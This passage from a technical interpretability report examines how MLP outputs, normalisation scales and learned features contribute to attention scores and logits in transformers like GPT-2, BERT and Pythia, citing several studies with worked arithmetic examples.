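Testing whether a layer's computation is linear requires removing the part that the stream carries forward, for example by predicting only the difference between the two streams. Comparing the fitted maps with the unchanged stream partly controls for this. Since the fitted maps did better, Yom Din and colleagues conclude that the computation contains more linear structure than the residual connection alone can explain, but they leave the reason open. In BERT, some of the improvement may come from rescaling, because the post-norm layout means that each normalisation applies a learned gain to the stream itself. A fitted matrix can reproduce an average rescaling of each coordinate, which the unchanged stream can't.

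A linear map can also fit one stream to another well and still predict many tokens wrongly. In the early layers of GPT-2, the token that scored highest after the linear map matched the model's top prediction only 28% to 45% of the time and was among its top ten 62% to 82% of the time. The maps also depend somewhat on the text used to fit them. When Yom Din and colleagues fitted them on Wikipedia and applied them to news, or the reverse, the match with GPT-2's top prediction fell by 5.5% and 8% on average, while the match for BERT hardly changed.

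### Linear substitutes for single layers

Replacing one kind of component at a time avoids the carry-forward problem, because the original stream stays in place and the linear map only has to produce what the component would have added. Yom Din and colleagues fitted separate matrices for the attention layers, MLPs and LayerNorms of a 24-layer GPT-2, then replaced all components of one kind from a chosen layer onwards.

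Replacing attention with a linear map did the least damage, even though the map acts on each token's vector separately and so prevents any exchange of information between tokens. Replacing MLPs or LayerNorms did more damage. A matrix can reproduce LayerNorm's mean subtraction and gain exactly, so the damage from replacing LayerNorm must come from its division by a standard deviation that varies with the input, or from its learned bias, which Yom Din and colleagues' maps could not include because they had no constant term.

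The experiment replaced two normalisations per layer over many layers and measured the final prediction, so its accuracy figures don't show how well a matrix approximates one LayerNorm. They don't necessarily conflict with the small losses calculated earlier, where a scale with a CV of 0.3 lowers R² only to 0.92. Small errors can accumulate across layers, as Menary and colleagues found when they added noise to vector lengths in every layer. Yom Din and colleagues suggest that replacing LayerNorms or MLPs gradually erodes the attention computation that follows.

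In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced one MLP at a time in six models with a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients). The regression predicted the MLP's output from its normalised input and was fitted on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Balogh then measured how much the model's perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss, where lower is better) rose on other text.

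| Model | Smallest rise in perplexity | Largest rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% (layer 8) | 12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.38% (layer 5) | 3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% (layer 5) | 117.9% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% (layer 12) | 28.6% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% (layer 6) | 31.7% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% (layer 10) | 513.2% (layer 0) |

Layer numbers start at 0. The figures for GPT-2 Medium leave out its first layer, where Balogh calls the effect of replacement catastrophic. Balogh tested only five or six layers in each of the three smaller Pythia models. Balogh claims that every model has middle layers where replacement degrades performance by less than 4%, but the paper's figures for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B contradict this.

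Tokens also differed in how much they needed the MLP's nonlinearity. Balogh trained a small classifier to choose between the MLP and its linear substitute for each token. In GPT-2 models, the classifier sent between 25% and 56% of tokens to the substitute while raising perplexity by less than 1%. It was only slightly better than chance at identifying which tokens needed the full MLP. It still worked because the substitute made almost no difference for most tokens and a large difference for a few. Token properties such as frequency and part of speech explained at most 1.3% of the variance in that difference.

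A small rise in perplexity is hard to interpret on its own, because the linear map may be accurate or later layers may depend little on that MLP. An R² for the MLP's output would help tell these explanations apart.

Balogh's maps run from the MLP's input to m, whereas a linear read runs from m to a later head, so the nonlinearity the maps remove does not affect whether m can predict a key. The maps are still relevant because if m is nearly a linear function of the stream that the MLP reads, then m is strongly correlated with the rest of the stream, r. A regression from m to the next head's key will then also capture much of r's contribution.

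### What the MLP's output cannot contain

An MLP in a pre-norm model reads a normalised copy of the stream, so it receives the stream's direction but not its length. In models that run attention before the MLP, the MLP reads the same stream r to which it adds its output m. Two tokens whose streams point in the same direction but differ in length therefore get the same m.

In the earlier four-coordinate example, m was the same on both tokens, while the rest of the stream was three times as long on the second. A head that reads the first coordinate receives 4/2.45, or 1.63, on the first token and 10/6.78, or 1.47, on the second. No function of m, linear or not, can predict both values.

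The drop from 1.63 to 1.47 is modest, even though m's contribution falls from 0.41 to 0.15, because r's contribution grows from 1.22 to 1.33 and makes up part of the loss. The earlier formulas miss this compensation because they assume that r is uncorrelated with m. When m is much smaller than r, the key depends almost entirely on the direction of r, and the length hardly matters. The unknown length matters most when m and r are similar in size and point in different directions.

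### Which errors a fitted map can correct

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores a head by its direct effect on the model's answer, ignoring all layers in between. The paper lists three sources of error in this score: the final normalisation, later attention layers that amplify or cancel what the head wrote, and later MLPs that transform it. It argues that a learned linear map could in principle correct for the first two, because both are linear in the head's output, but not for later MLPs.

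This is correct only if the normalisation scale and the attention weights stay fixed. The scale varies from one generated token to the next, as the paper notes, and attention weights change from text to text. A single map for many tokens can therefore correct only for the average scale and the average effect of the attention weights. To correct every token, a map would need the recorded scale and attention weights as inputs. The limits that the paper attributes to MLPs therefore apply to some degree to all three sources.

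Fits to changes in activations raise a similar issue. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied fine-tuning methods that train a model to behave the same whether or not misleading text surrounds a prompt. For Gemma-3-4B, they measured how fine-tuning changed the outputs of attention and the MLP in layer 13, and fitted an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from one change to the other. The fit was strongly linear for three methods taken together, but was weaker between layers that were farther apart. Under the same procedure, ordinary fine-tuning without a consistency objective gave an R² of only 0.20.

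These fits run from attention to an MLP, while this report concerns the reverse order, but they cross both a normalisation and the MLP's nonlinear function. Any smooth function is approximately linear for small changes, with a slope that depends on the starting point. A good affine fit to changes suggests that one slope works for many prompts, even if the layer isn't linear over its full range.

The fit also used only 96 pairs, from 32 prompts and three methods that shift the model in similar directions, while each vector has 2,560 coordinates. With that many inputs, an ordinary regression could match any 96 targets exactly. The low figure for the control suggests that the ridge penalty, or some other part of the procedure, prevented this. Even so, the result is weak evidence about how an MLP and an attention head interact on ordinary text.

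### A probe with the form of an attention head

The information a probe recovers depends on the probe's form. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) describes a long dispute over which form to use. Some researchers prefer linear probes because a model's last layer is linear. Others want a probe powerful enough to find all the information present. A third group wants the probe to be as simple as possible, so that a good score reflects the representation and not the probe's own learning.

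Pimentel and colleagues propose that a probe's form should depend on the question being asked. To measure how much information a component could extract from its input, a probe should have exactly the form of that component, which they call the architectural bottleneck principle. This leads to a linear probe for a final layer that applies a linear map and a softmax, but an attention head requires a probe with the form of an attention head.

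Their attentional probe takes the vectors of all words in a sentence and computes scores as a head does:

score(i, j) = (K rᵢ) · (Q rⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the vector of word i, and K and Q are key and query matrices of the same size as the model's own. K and Q start from random values and are trained while the model's weights stay frozen. A softmax turns the scores into weights between pairs of words. The probe then assigns a probability to every possible syntax tree of the sentence, where a tree is a set of links from each word to the word it depends on. A tree's probability is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees. A known formula computes this sum without listing the trees.

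Pimentel and colleagues measure the probe's success by how many bits of uncertainty about the correct tree it removes. They compare this with the total information the sentence contains about the tree, which they estimate with a deep neural network at 31.2 bits per sentence for English.

| Model | Best layer | Bits extracted | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
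| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

An untrained model with BERT's architecture gave no comparable result, so the information becomes available through training. The pattern was similar in Basque, Tamil and Turkish.

A restricted version of the probe used the same matrix for keys and queries, as some earlier probes had in effect done. It extracted only about 23 bits, 5 fewer than the unrestricted probe. Its scores are symmetric, so unlike an attention head, it can't score the link from word i to word j differently from the link from j to i. The 5 bits it missed because of this symmetry were still available to an attention head.

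Pimentel and colleagues then used the same method to read syntax trees from the attention weights of BERT's own heads. No head's weights closely resembled a syntax tree. The researchers conclude that heads could extract most of the syntactic information, but that it is still unknown whether BERT uses it. Several heads might each use part of it, and testing one head at a time would not detect that.

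For a head in a pre-norm model, the principle implies that the probe should normalise the stream first, as the model does. BERT's post-norm layout made this step unnecessary, because its attention layers read vectors that are already normalised. Normalising can change what a linear probe recovers. Suppose the target is one coordinate of the normalised vector, and the length L of the raw vector varies independently of its direction. A linear map from the raw vector then has a maximum R² of 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is the coefficient of variation of L, the same ceiling as for a read under an independently varying scale. A map from the normalised vector would reach an R² of 1. A probe that only classifies a coordinate as positive or negative loses nothing by using the raw vector, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign, but the length does matter if the threshold isn't zero.

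The principle also limits what a probe on the MLP's output m alone can show, because no head reads m alone. A probe would imitate a head more closely if it divided m by the recorded scale s and then applied query and key matrices of the head's size. It would then measure how much a head could extract from m if the head could separate m from the rest of the stream.

### How a probe's score can be too high or too low

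The result for BERT suggests that a probe can recover information that the head does not use. This risk is larger for a linear probe with access to all of m, because the probe can use the many dimensions that the head's query matrix discards.

A probe on m can also miss information that the head uses, because another layer may have written it to the stream. If an early attention layer records that a token is the second word of a name, and the MLP writes nothing related to this, a probe on m won't find that information, but the head may attend to the token because of it. A probe on m can also miss information carried by the length of the stream. As shown above, the same m can reach the head at different scales, so a property that affects only the length of r will change the key without changing m.

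A linear read of one token's vector also cannot use information stored at other tokens. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (Du and Ma, 2026) gives a measured example from a different kind of model, the continuous language diffusion model, which generates text by refining a vector for each token and converts the vectors into tokens at the end. In one such model, ELF, the converter is a full network that reads all the vectors together. Du and Ma replaced it with a single affine map that reads each vector separately. The map chose the same token as the network 97.17% of the time, and 95.74% of the time in a second model, AURORA.

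They then kept eight vectors in each sequence fixed and altered the vectors around them. At one alteration strength, the full network's choice changed for between 1.07% and 2.44% of the fixed vectors, depending on the version of ELF. The affine map's choice could not change, because its input was the same. A linear read of an attention score has the same limitation when the query comes from another token.

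The few disagreements between the affine map and the full network raised the text's perplexity under a separate language model from 24.7 to about 26.3. Du and Ma also corrected half of the disagreements in each sequence and varied which half, so all the corrected texts agreed with the network equally often. Correcting rare tokens first improved perplexity more than correcting tokens at random, while starting with the tokens on which the network's choice had been closest did worse than random. How much an unexplained remainder matters therefore depends on more than its size, and the same caution applies to the part of a key that a linear read misses.

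These results are about the step from vectors to output tokens, and they are counts of matching decisions rather than the R² a regression would report. They don't include an estimate for an MLP and a later head.

### Features spread over several dimensions

Many probes fit a single direction in the stream. This works for a property that increases along a line, but some properties need more than one dimension. Suppose an MLP writes the day of the week as one of seven equally spaced points on a circle, with Sunday at the far right. A probe that reads only the horizontal coordinate gives Monday and Saturday the same value, and likewise Tuesday and Friday. Other directions can separate all seven days, but any single direction captures exactly half of the points' variance.

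A linear regression on both coordinates can still fit poorly if the target is badly chosen. Predicting the number of the day, from 0 for Sunday to 6 for Saturday, gives an R² of 0.66, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours on the circle but their numbers are the furthest apart. A researcher might conclude that a third of the information about the day is missing, even though the two coordinates determine the day completely.

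A regression that predicts the head's own key avoids both problems. It fits a separate row of coefficients for each coordinate of the key, so it can map the whole circle. If the head's key matrix copies the circle or rotates it by one day, the best linear read reproduces the result exactly, leaving aside r and the normalisation scale. A map restricted to a single direction would again explain only half of the variance. Fitting the regression doesn't require knowing that the circle represents days or which property the head uses.

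For the same reason, having many dimensions does not by itself make a feature the cause of a low R² in a linear read of m. A high R² also doesn't guarantee that the regression has captured a particular feature. If a key has 64 coordinates with equal variance and the circle occupies two of them, missing the circle entirely lowers the total R² by only about 0.03, even if the head's attention depends only on the circle.

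## What is left over when a head's scores are split by source

A regression from an MLP's output m to a head's keys also picks up the effects of other layers. A researcher who has the model's weights can avoid this by splitting the head's score between two tokens into separate terms for the sources that produced it. The split is possible because the head's query and key matrices are known and the stream is a sum of recorded vectors. Whatever the listed sources don't account for is the remainder.

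### Multiplying out one score

Take a head that scores token j for a query at token i. The split has five steps:

1. Record what each earlier layer added to the stream at both tokens. Call the vectors at the query's token x₁, x₂, … and those at the key's token y₁, y₂, …
2. Record the normalisation scales at the two tokens, s and s′.
3. Apply the head's fixed matrices, here called Q and K, to each vector separately. The query is then the sum of all Qxₐ/s plus a constant c_q, and the key is the sum of all Ky_b/s′ plus a constant c_k.
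4. Multiply the two sums out:

   score = Σₐ Σ_b (Qxₐ)·(Ky_b)/(s s′) + Σₐ (Qxₐ)·c_k/s + Σ_b c_q·(Ky_b)/s′ + c_q·c_k

5. Add up the terms that contain the source of interest and compare them with the whole score.

The model also divides every score by the square root of the head's size, which rescales all terms equally. If the model rotates queries and keys by position, the rotation acts on each vector separately, so the sum stays exact.

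For a head in the last layer of a 12-layer model, each token's stream has 23 sources (the embedding, 11 attention layers and 11 MLPs), which gives 529 products. Together with the constant terms, these products add up to the model's score, apart from rounding. There is a remainder only if the list of sources omits or approximates one.

Suppose an MLP contributes (1.5, 0) to a key, after division by the scale, and the rest of the stream contributes (0.5, 1). A query of (2, 1) gives a score of 5, with 3 from the MLP and 2 from the rest. A query of (−1, 2) gives a score of 0, with −1.5 from the MLP and 1.5 from the rest. The MLP supplies 60% of the first score, but its share of the second is undefined because the total is 0. A regression from m alone would predict the same score for both queries, because m is the same, while the split gets both right because it uses the recorded query.

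A researcher can summarise an MLP's contribution over many tokens by dividing the covariance between its term and the score by the variance of the score. These shares sum to 1 over all sources, though a single share can be negative or greater than 1. A share is not an R², because the split uses the query and both scales, which a linear read of m doesn't have.

### Splitting by learned features

One layer's output usually mixes many properties, so researchers often split the stream into smaller pieces with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called a feature. If feature i has direction dᵢ and strength zᵢ at a token, the autoencoder approximates the stream there as the sum of all zᵢdᵢ plus a fixed bias.

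Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, put this sum into a head's score. In the notation used here, the result is

score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ z′ⱼ wᵢⱼ + bias terms, with wᵢⱼ = (Qdᵢ)·(Kdⱼ)/√(head size)

The strengths z belong to the query's token and z′ to the key's token. Liu and Deng write the formula with a single set of strengths, which is correct only when a token attends to itself. The weights wᵢⱼ don't depend on any text. With the 16,384 features Liu and Deng use for each layer of Gemma-2-9B, one head has about 268 million of these weights.

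The formula omits the autoencoder's error e in reconstructing the stream, which contributes terms of its own, including products of e with every feature on the other side. The derivation also leaves out normalisation. In their experiments, Liu and Deng normalise each feature's direction separately before applying the head's matrices, which gives the query or key that the head would compute if that feature made up the entire stream.

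Liu and Deng checked this shortcut by comparing feature rankings with and without it in 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B. The mean rank correlation in each layer ranged from 0.902 to 0.985 for queries and from 0.876 to 0.980 for keys. This shows that the lengths of the feature directions hardly affect the ranking, but it doesn't test the effect of the scale from the actual text, which neither version uses. They did not measure that effect because they wanted a method that needs no text.

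For a given pair of tokens, the real scales are the same for every feature, so they change the size of the contributions but not which pair of features contributes most. If a feature supplies a vector one third as long as the stream at each of the two tokens, its real contribution to the score is one ninth of what you would get by normalising the feature separately. With two keys, a score lead of 4 gives the leading key 98% of the attention, while a lead of 4/9 gives it 61%.

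Liu and Deng's counts of query specialists depend on how the features are normalised. They simulated attention by applying a softmax to the scores between features, and larger scores make the softmax output more concentrated. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gave more than 95% of its simulated attention to ten other features. On average across layers, 53.82% of features in Gemma-2-9B and 9.75% in Llama-3.1-8B met this criterion.

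They also tested the predictions on real text by removing one feature from the stream and observing the next attention layer. Removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention by a median KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of 0.010 to 0.246, depending on the layer and model. Removing a comparison feature at the same token changed it by at most 0.0017. The specialist had the larger effect in 93% to 100% of pairs.

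The weights therefore help identify features that affect the next head, but the gap between the two groups probably overstates how much. Liu and Deng matched the features in each pair on the length of their directions but didn't match how strongly they were active in the text. They tested each specialist at the token where it is most active, so they probably removed a longer vector for the specialist than for its comparison feature.

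These features describe the whole residual stream, so a large term for one of them doesn't show that a particular MLP wrote it. Several layers may have contributed to the same direction. Finding the MLP's part requires splitting m itself, or splitting the scores by component as well as by feature.

### What the average query explains

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a related dictionary called a crosscoder, which rebuilds the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The paper separates what a head does on average from what it does for a particular text. It computes the mean vector that enters the attention layer at each position, then trains the crosscoder only on deviations from this mean. Each query and each key therefore has a mean part and a part specific to the text, so multiplying a query by a key gives four terms.

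| Term | What it describes | Can a linear read of the key's token predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean query, mean key | How attention depends on position alone | It is a constant for a fixed pair of positions |
| Mean query, specific key | Tokens that attract attention whatever the query is | Yes, because it is linear in the key's features |
| Specific query, mean key | Queries that raise or lower their scores for all tokens | No, but the softmax removes most of it |
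| Specific query, specific key | Particular pairs of tokens that match | No, if the query varies independently of the key |

The third term mostly disappears in the softmax because it is usually almost the same for every key. For a fixed pair of positions, a linear read of the key side can therefore explain only the second term. Let V₂ and V₄ be the variances of the second and fourth terms after subtracting each query's mean score. If the specific query is independent of the key, the highest possible R² is

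V₂/(V₂ + V₄)

This is another form of the earlier loss from a varying query. If the fourth term has three times the variance of the second, the ceiling is 0.25, even when the key is known exactly. The ceiling should be high for a head that attends to full stops regardless of the query, and low for a head that has to find the token matching a question, because most of the latter's score comes from the fourth term. For that head, a linear read of an MLP's output will predict scores poorly even if the MLP wrote the entire key, though it could still predict the key itself well.

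The four terms add up to the score of the rebuilt vectors, which can differ from the model's score. The paper reports how much of its performance TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, keeps when it uses rebuilt activations. On a scale where 1 means no loss, the result fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. These figures come from a study of MLPs and don't measure errors in attention scores, but they suggest that a dictionary's remainder can be large in later layers.

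The paper defers a detailed treatment of LayerNorm. Its formula starts from the vector that enters the attention layer, so the mean and specific parts already include the normalisation scale. This keeps the multiplication exact for the vectors used, but the four terms don't separate a change in scale from a change in content. The same MLP output can produce a different specific key on another token just because the scale has changed.

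The fourth term splits further into pairs of features, with the same kind of coefficient that Liu and Deng use. In the paper's example, one pair interacts much more strongly than any other pair active at the two tokens. If most heads worked this way, a short list of pairs would describe their scores well, but one example isn't enough to show that they do.

### Subspaces found from matching queries and keys

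A trained dictionary isn't the only way to obtain features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for them directly in a head's queries and keys. Their method starts with a property chosen by the researcher, such as the category of a word. For each query q they collect one key that matches it on this property and one that doesn't, while keeping other properties the same as far as possible. They then compute

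ΔC = average of qkᵀ over matching pairs − average of qkᵀ over non-matching pairs

The matrix qkᵀ contains every coordinate of the query multiplied by every coordinate of the key. Other properties contribute equally to both averages, so they cancel in the difference ΔC. A singular value decomposition then breaks ΔC into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, ordered by strength. Lee and colleagues keep as many pairs as they need to capture 99% of the sum of the squared entries of ΔC. The number of pairs kept is the rank of the feature.

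The first test of the method used single attention heads trained on artificial data with two hidden properties of known rank. The method recovered the correct ranks as long as they added up to less than the head's size. When the sum was larger, the head represented both properties in shared directions and the method could no longer separate them. In heads large enough for both properties, swapping the parts of two keys that encode them moved all the attention from one token to the other.

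Lee and colleagues studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits or vehicles, had rank 1. Swapping the resulting five-dimensional part between an item of the requested category and another item moved only some of the attention, though much more than swapping a random part of the same size. They take this as a sign that these heads use further features that the method had not captured.

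Another experiment used prompts that place nine objects in nine lettered boxes and then ask which box holds one of them. A head can find the answer by the object's position in the list or by its identity. Lee and colleagues found a subspace of rank 2 or 3 for the order and one of rank 9 or 10 for the identity. Swapping either part moved some of the attention between the correct box and another, and swapping both moved most of it. So two features spanning 11 to 13 of the head's 128 dimensions controlled most of this choice, at least in the heads the paper illustrates. Those heads come from a group of nine that picked out the correct box at least 30% of the time.

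To see how much of a score the features account for, Lee and colleagues split the query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder. Multiplying each part by the keys gives three sets of scores that add up exactly to the original. In the one sentence they demonstrate this on, identity contributes more than order, and the remainder is still needed. They don't give an average over many prompts, so the share of a typical score that comes from the two features is unknown. The amount of attention moved by a swap can't replace this figure, because a softmax turns a modest change in score into a large change in attention when two tokens have similar scores.

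The size of each part also depends on choices in the method. If the order and identity subspaces overlap, the overlap is counted as order, because order is removed first. The method splits only the query, so the order term can include anything else the key contains along the order directions. A random subspace is also a weak control. Lee and colleagues found that the directions in which queries and keys vary most encode order, so swapping the same number of those directions would be a stricter test.

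The split needs no assumption about the scale because these queries and keys have already passed through normalisation, but it doesn't show which layer supplied a feature. Projecting an MLP's part of the key, Km/s′, onto the order subspace would combine the two methods and show how much of the order information in the key came directly from that MLP.

### Effects that bypass the list

Each of these terms measures a source's direct effect on a score at the recorded scale, but removing the source can change the score by a different amount.

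Splitting a head's scores by source is exact for the recorded run, but only approximately predicts the scores when a source is removed. One reason is that removing a source changes the normalisation scale, which resizes every other contribution, even if K maps the removed source to zero. Experiments that fix or remove normalisation have measured this error.

The error could differ greatly between models and tokens, because some streams have coordinates with unusually large values. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that, at the tokens that carry the content of a request, a single coordinate holds 59% of the stream's variance in a Qwen model and 32% in a Llama model, compared with 1.4% in OLMo-3. The same coordinate does not dominate at the token just before Llama's answer. A component that writes to such a coordinate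 can change the scale considerably, even if the head ignores that coordinate.

The second reason is that the direct term leaves out any effect a source has on a distant head through the layers in between. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, which scores heads by the same kind of direct term, notes that this term should be more accurate near the end of the network, where fewer layers remain.

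Disabling the 50 heads with the highest direct-contribution scores in Qwen3-8B reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000, so these heads were clearly important as a group. But the researchers also measured each head's total effect by changing its output and running the rest of the model. The top ten heads by total effect included only two of the top ten by direct contribution in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. Some of the disagreement may arise because heads can compensate for one another when only one changes.

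We said earlier that a learned linear map can correct for rescaling and later attention but not for later MLPs. This contrast doesn't apply in the same way to a split that uses recorded values. For one token, rescaling and later attention are both linear once the scale and the attention weights are known. Each hidden unit in a ReLU MLP either passes its input on or outputs zero, so once we know which units were active, the MLP's output for that token is a linear function of its input plus a constant.

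The three cases differ in how much the split has to record. A normalisation needs one number per token, an attention head needs one weight for each token it reads, and an MLP may need a value for each of several thousand hidden units. These values also change when the researcher removes a source, and the removal is more likely to change some of the MLP's thousands of values than to change the normalisation's scale by much.

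The crosscoder paper reports how strongly features mix inside an MLP. At a typical neuron, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of the summed absolute contributions of all features. Keeping just the largest feature at every neuron retained 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovers. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on mixing raised the retained share to 63%. So assigning each neuron's output to one feature in a standard crosscoder would miss most of what the MLP does.

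### When the parts add up to too much

An exact split is also easy to get wrong when a model normalises the outputs of its layers. Reblitz-Richardson found this in OLMo-3 while measuring how much each attention head writes along a chosen direction of the residual stream. The heads' contributions should have added up to what the attention layer wrote, but their sum was about three times too large.

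The cause is a missing division. In this model the attention layer first adds its heads' outputs together, then normalises the total and adds the result to the stream. For head outputs o₁, o₂, … with total o, the stream receives

γ ⊙ o / RMS(o)

A split that uses the raw outputs leaves out both RMS(o) and the gain γ. Suppose two heads output (2, 4) and (1, −1) and the gain is 1. Their total is (3, 3), which has a root mean square of 3, so the stream receives (1, 1). In the first coordinate, the raw outputs add up to 3, although the layer wrote only 1. Dividing each head's output by the recorded RMS of 3 gives contributions of 0.67 and 0.33, which add up to 1. The gain multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number, so each head's output has to be multiplied by it too.

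In this example, the error leaves each head's share of the total unchanged. Comparisons between layers are less reliable because each layer has its own gain and an RMS that also varies by token. The same problem affects an MLP's raw output, m. The MLP's direct contribution to a later key starts from the normalised vector that enters the stream, so using m instead could make the MLP look several times more or less important than it is.

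Reblitz-Richardson recommends comparing the sum of the parts with the actual result and rejecting sums that are too large as well as too small. A check that only requires the sum to reach 90% of the result would have passed a sum of 300%. The evidence comes from one research programme, but the arithmetic applies to any model that normalises layer outputs. For attention scores, the difference between the sum and the recorded score is a better measure than their ratio, because large contributions can cancel and leave a score near zero.

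## What changes when normalisation is held fixed or removed

Splitting a head's score using the recorded scales is exact, but it doesn't show how much the scale matters. Researchers have studied this by measuring how much the scale varies, holding it constant while changing something else, and retraining models to work without it.

### How much the scale varies between tokens

In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) cites earlier measurements in which the normalisation scale in GPT-2 small varies little from token to token. The exceptions are the first token of a text and the end-of-text token that separates documents, which both have much larger scales. Heimersheim gives no coefficient of variation (CV) for the other tokens. The closest available figure is a CV of about 0.12, implied by the vector lengths that Menary and colleagues measured in their arithmetic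 model. It gives a ceiling 1/(1 + CV²) of about 0.985.

Baroni and colleagues measured the length of residual stream vectors in GPT-2 Medium on 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. In layer 3, attention raises the length of the first token's vector from about 500 to 3,600. In such models, the first token's vector is typically close to ten times as long as the others.

This barely affects the ceiling if the MLP's output is about the same size on every token. Suppose one token in 512 has ten times the scale shared by all the others. The CV of s is then 0.39, but the formula uses the CV of 1/s, which is only 0.04 because a huge scale can't push 1/s below zero. The ceiling is therefore 0.998, whereas using the CV of s by mistake would give 0.87.

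R² falls further, to 0.87, if the MLP's output is also ten times as long on the first token. The head then receives a contribution of ordinary size, but the regression predicts it from an input ten times too large. One such token in 512 is enough to cause this drop. Leaving first tokens out of the regression avoids the problem.

Some models have many more outliers. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) measures vector lengths in small looped models, which apply the same layers several times. In a 44-million-parameter model trained with a loss after every loop and an RMSNorm before each prediction, the mean length at the last loop was 63,347 and the median was 2,986. With a loss after the last loop only, the mean was 5,644 and the median was 5,493. The spread of the scale therefore depends on how a model was trained, and a figure from one architecture may not hold for another. If a share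 p of tokens has extremely large scales and the rest all have similar scales, the ceiling is about 1 − p, again assuming that the MLP's output doesn't vary with the scale.

Growth in scale with depth is different from variation in scale between tokens. If every token's scale doubles between layer 10 and layer 20, the CV is the same at both layers, and the regression coefficients at layer 20 are half as large. Growth lowers R² only by reducing the share of the stream that an early MLP supplies. It would count as variation if a researcher fitted one map to keys from both layers together. With equal numbers of tokens from each layer, scales of 1 and 2 would limit R² to 0.90.

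*Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) describes two designs that limit this growth, the peri-layernorm layout and LayerNorm Scaling. LayerNorm Scaling rescales activations by a factor that depends on the layer's index. Because this factor is the same for every token, a linear read can account for it exactly.

### The frozen scale and its error

The frozen scale is most common in direct logit attribution, a method that estimates how much a component contributes to the model's prediction. A transformer normalises the last stream vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix W to produce a score, or logit, for each possible next token. If c is the part of the stream vector that one component wrote and s is the recorded scale, the method estimates that component's contribution as Wc/s, leaving out constants and the parts of LayerNorm that W can absorb.

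Removing the component also changes the scale, from s to s′. The actual change in the logits is Wx/s − W(x − c)/s′, so the estimate is wrong by

W(x − c)(1/s′ − 1/s)

The error is proportional to everything that remains in the stream, so it can be large even when the component is small.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the change in a token's logit after they alter a head in the last layer as

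change = (s/s′ − 1) × original logit + (s/s′) × change in direct effect

Suppose a logit is 15, of which a head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes s/s′ equal to 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21, less than half the 0.5 drop expected with the scale frozen.

Rushing and Nanda tested how replacing an attention head's output changes the normalisation scale. They used a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, where attention and the MLP in a layer run in parallel, so no other layer can respond to the change. They ran the model on a million tokens and kept the 2% on which the head had the largest direct effect. Replacing the head's output with its output from unrelated text lowered the scale on 90.66% of these tokens, replacing it with its average output lowered the scale on 98.75%, and replacing it with zero lowered the scale on all of them.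 They suggest that a head's output often points in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it reduces the stream's norm. The percentages may be lower on ordinary tokens, because the test used only tokens with strong effects.

Setting another last-layer head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing to it. Across their experiments, Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair (a model's tendency to compensate for a removed component) to the change in scale alone.

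Baroni and colleagues tested the frozen estimate on the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared it with the result of subtracting a head's output and recomputing the normalisation. The estimate's mean absolute error was 49% of the mean absolute effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

An error this large can occur even when the scale varies little. Suppose a head adds 0.3 to a logit of 15 and removing it lowers the scale by 0.7%. The other 14.7 grows by 0.10, so the logit falls by 0.20, and the frozen estimate of 0.3 is about 50% too high. A CV of 0.007 between tokens would lower the R² ceiling by only 0.00005, because R² measures the error against the variance of the whole target, while attribution error is measured against the effect of one component.

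The 49% may also include errors that don't affect predictions. Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit before measuring, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. Baroni and colleagues' formula doesn't subtract it, so if the logits share a large offset, the formula counts rescaling that offset as error even though the predicted probabilities stay the same.

### Neurons that act through the scale

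Some MLP neurons (hidden units) affect the output mostly by changing the normalisation scale. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP that write long vectors to the residual stream but hardly change any logit directly. They call these entropy neurons, and other researchers call them confidence neurons.

These neurons write to directions that the unembedding matrix maps nearly to zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions, even though its matrix turns 768 coordinates into 50,257 logits. A vector in these directions adds length to the stream, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger scale and all the logits shrink together.

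For example, suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give the first a probability of 0.87. A neuron that writes a vector orthogonal to the stream and three quarters as long raises the scale by 25%. The logits become 3.2, 1.6 and 0, so the first token is still the most likely, but its probability falls to 0.80.

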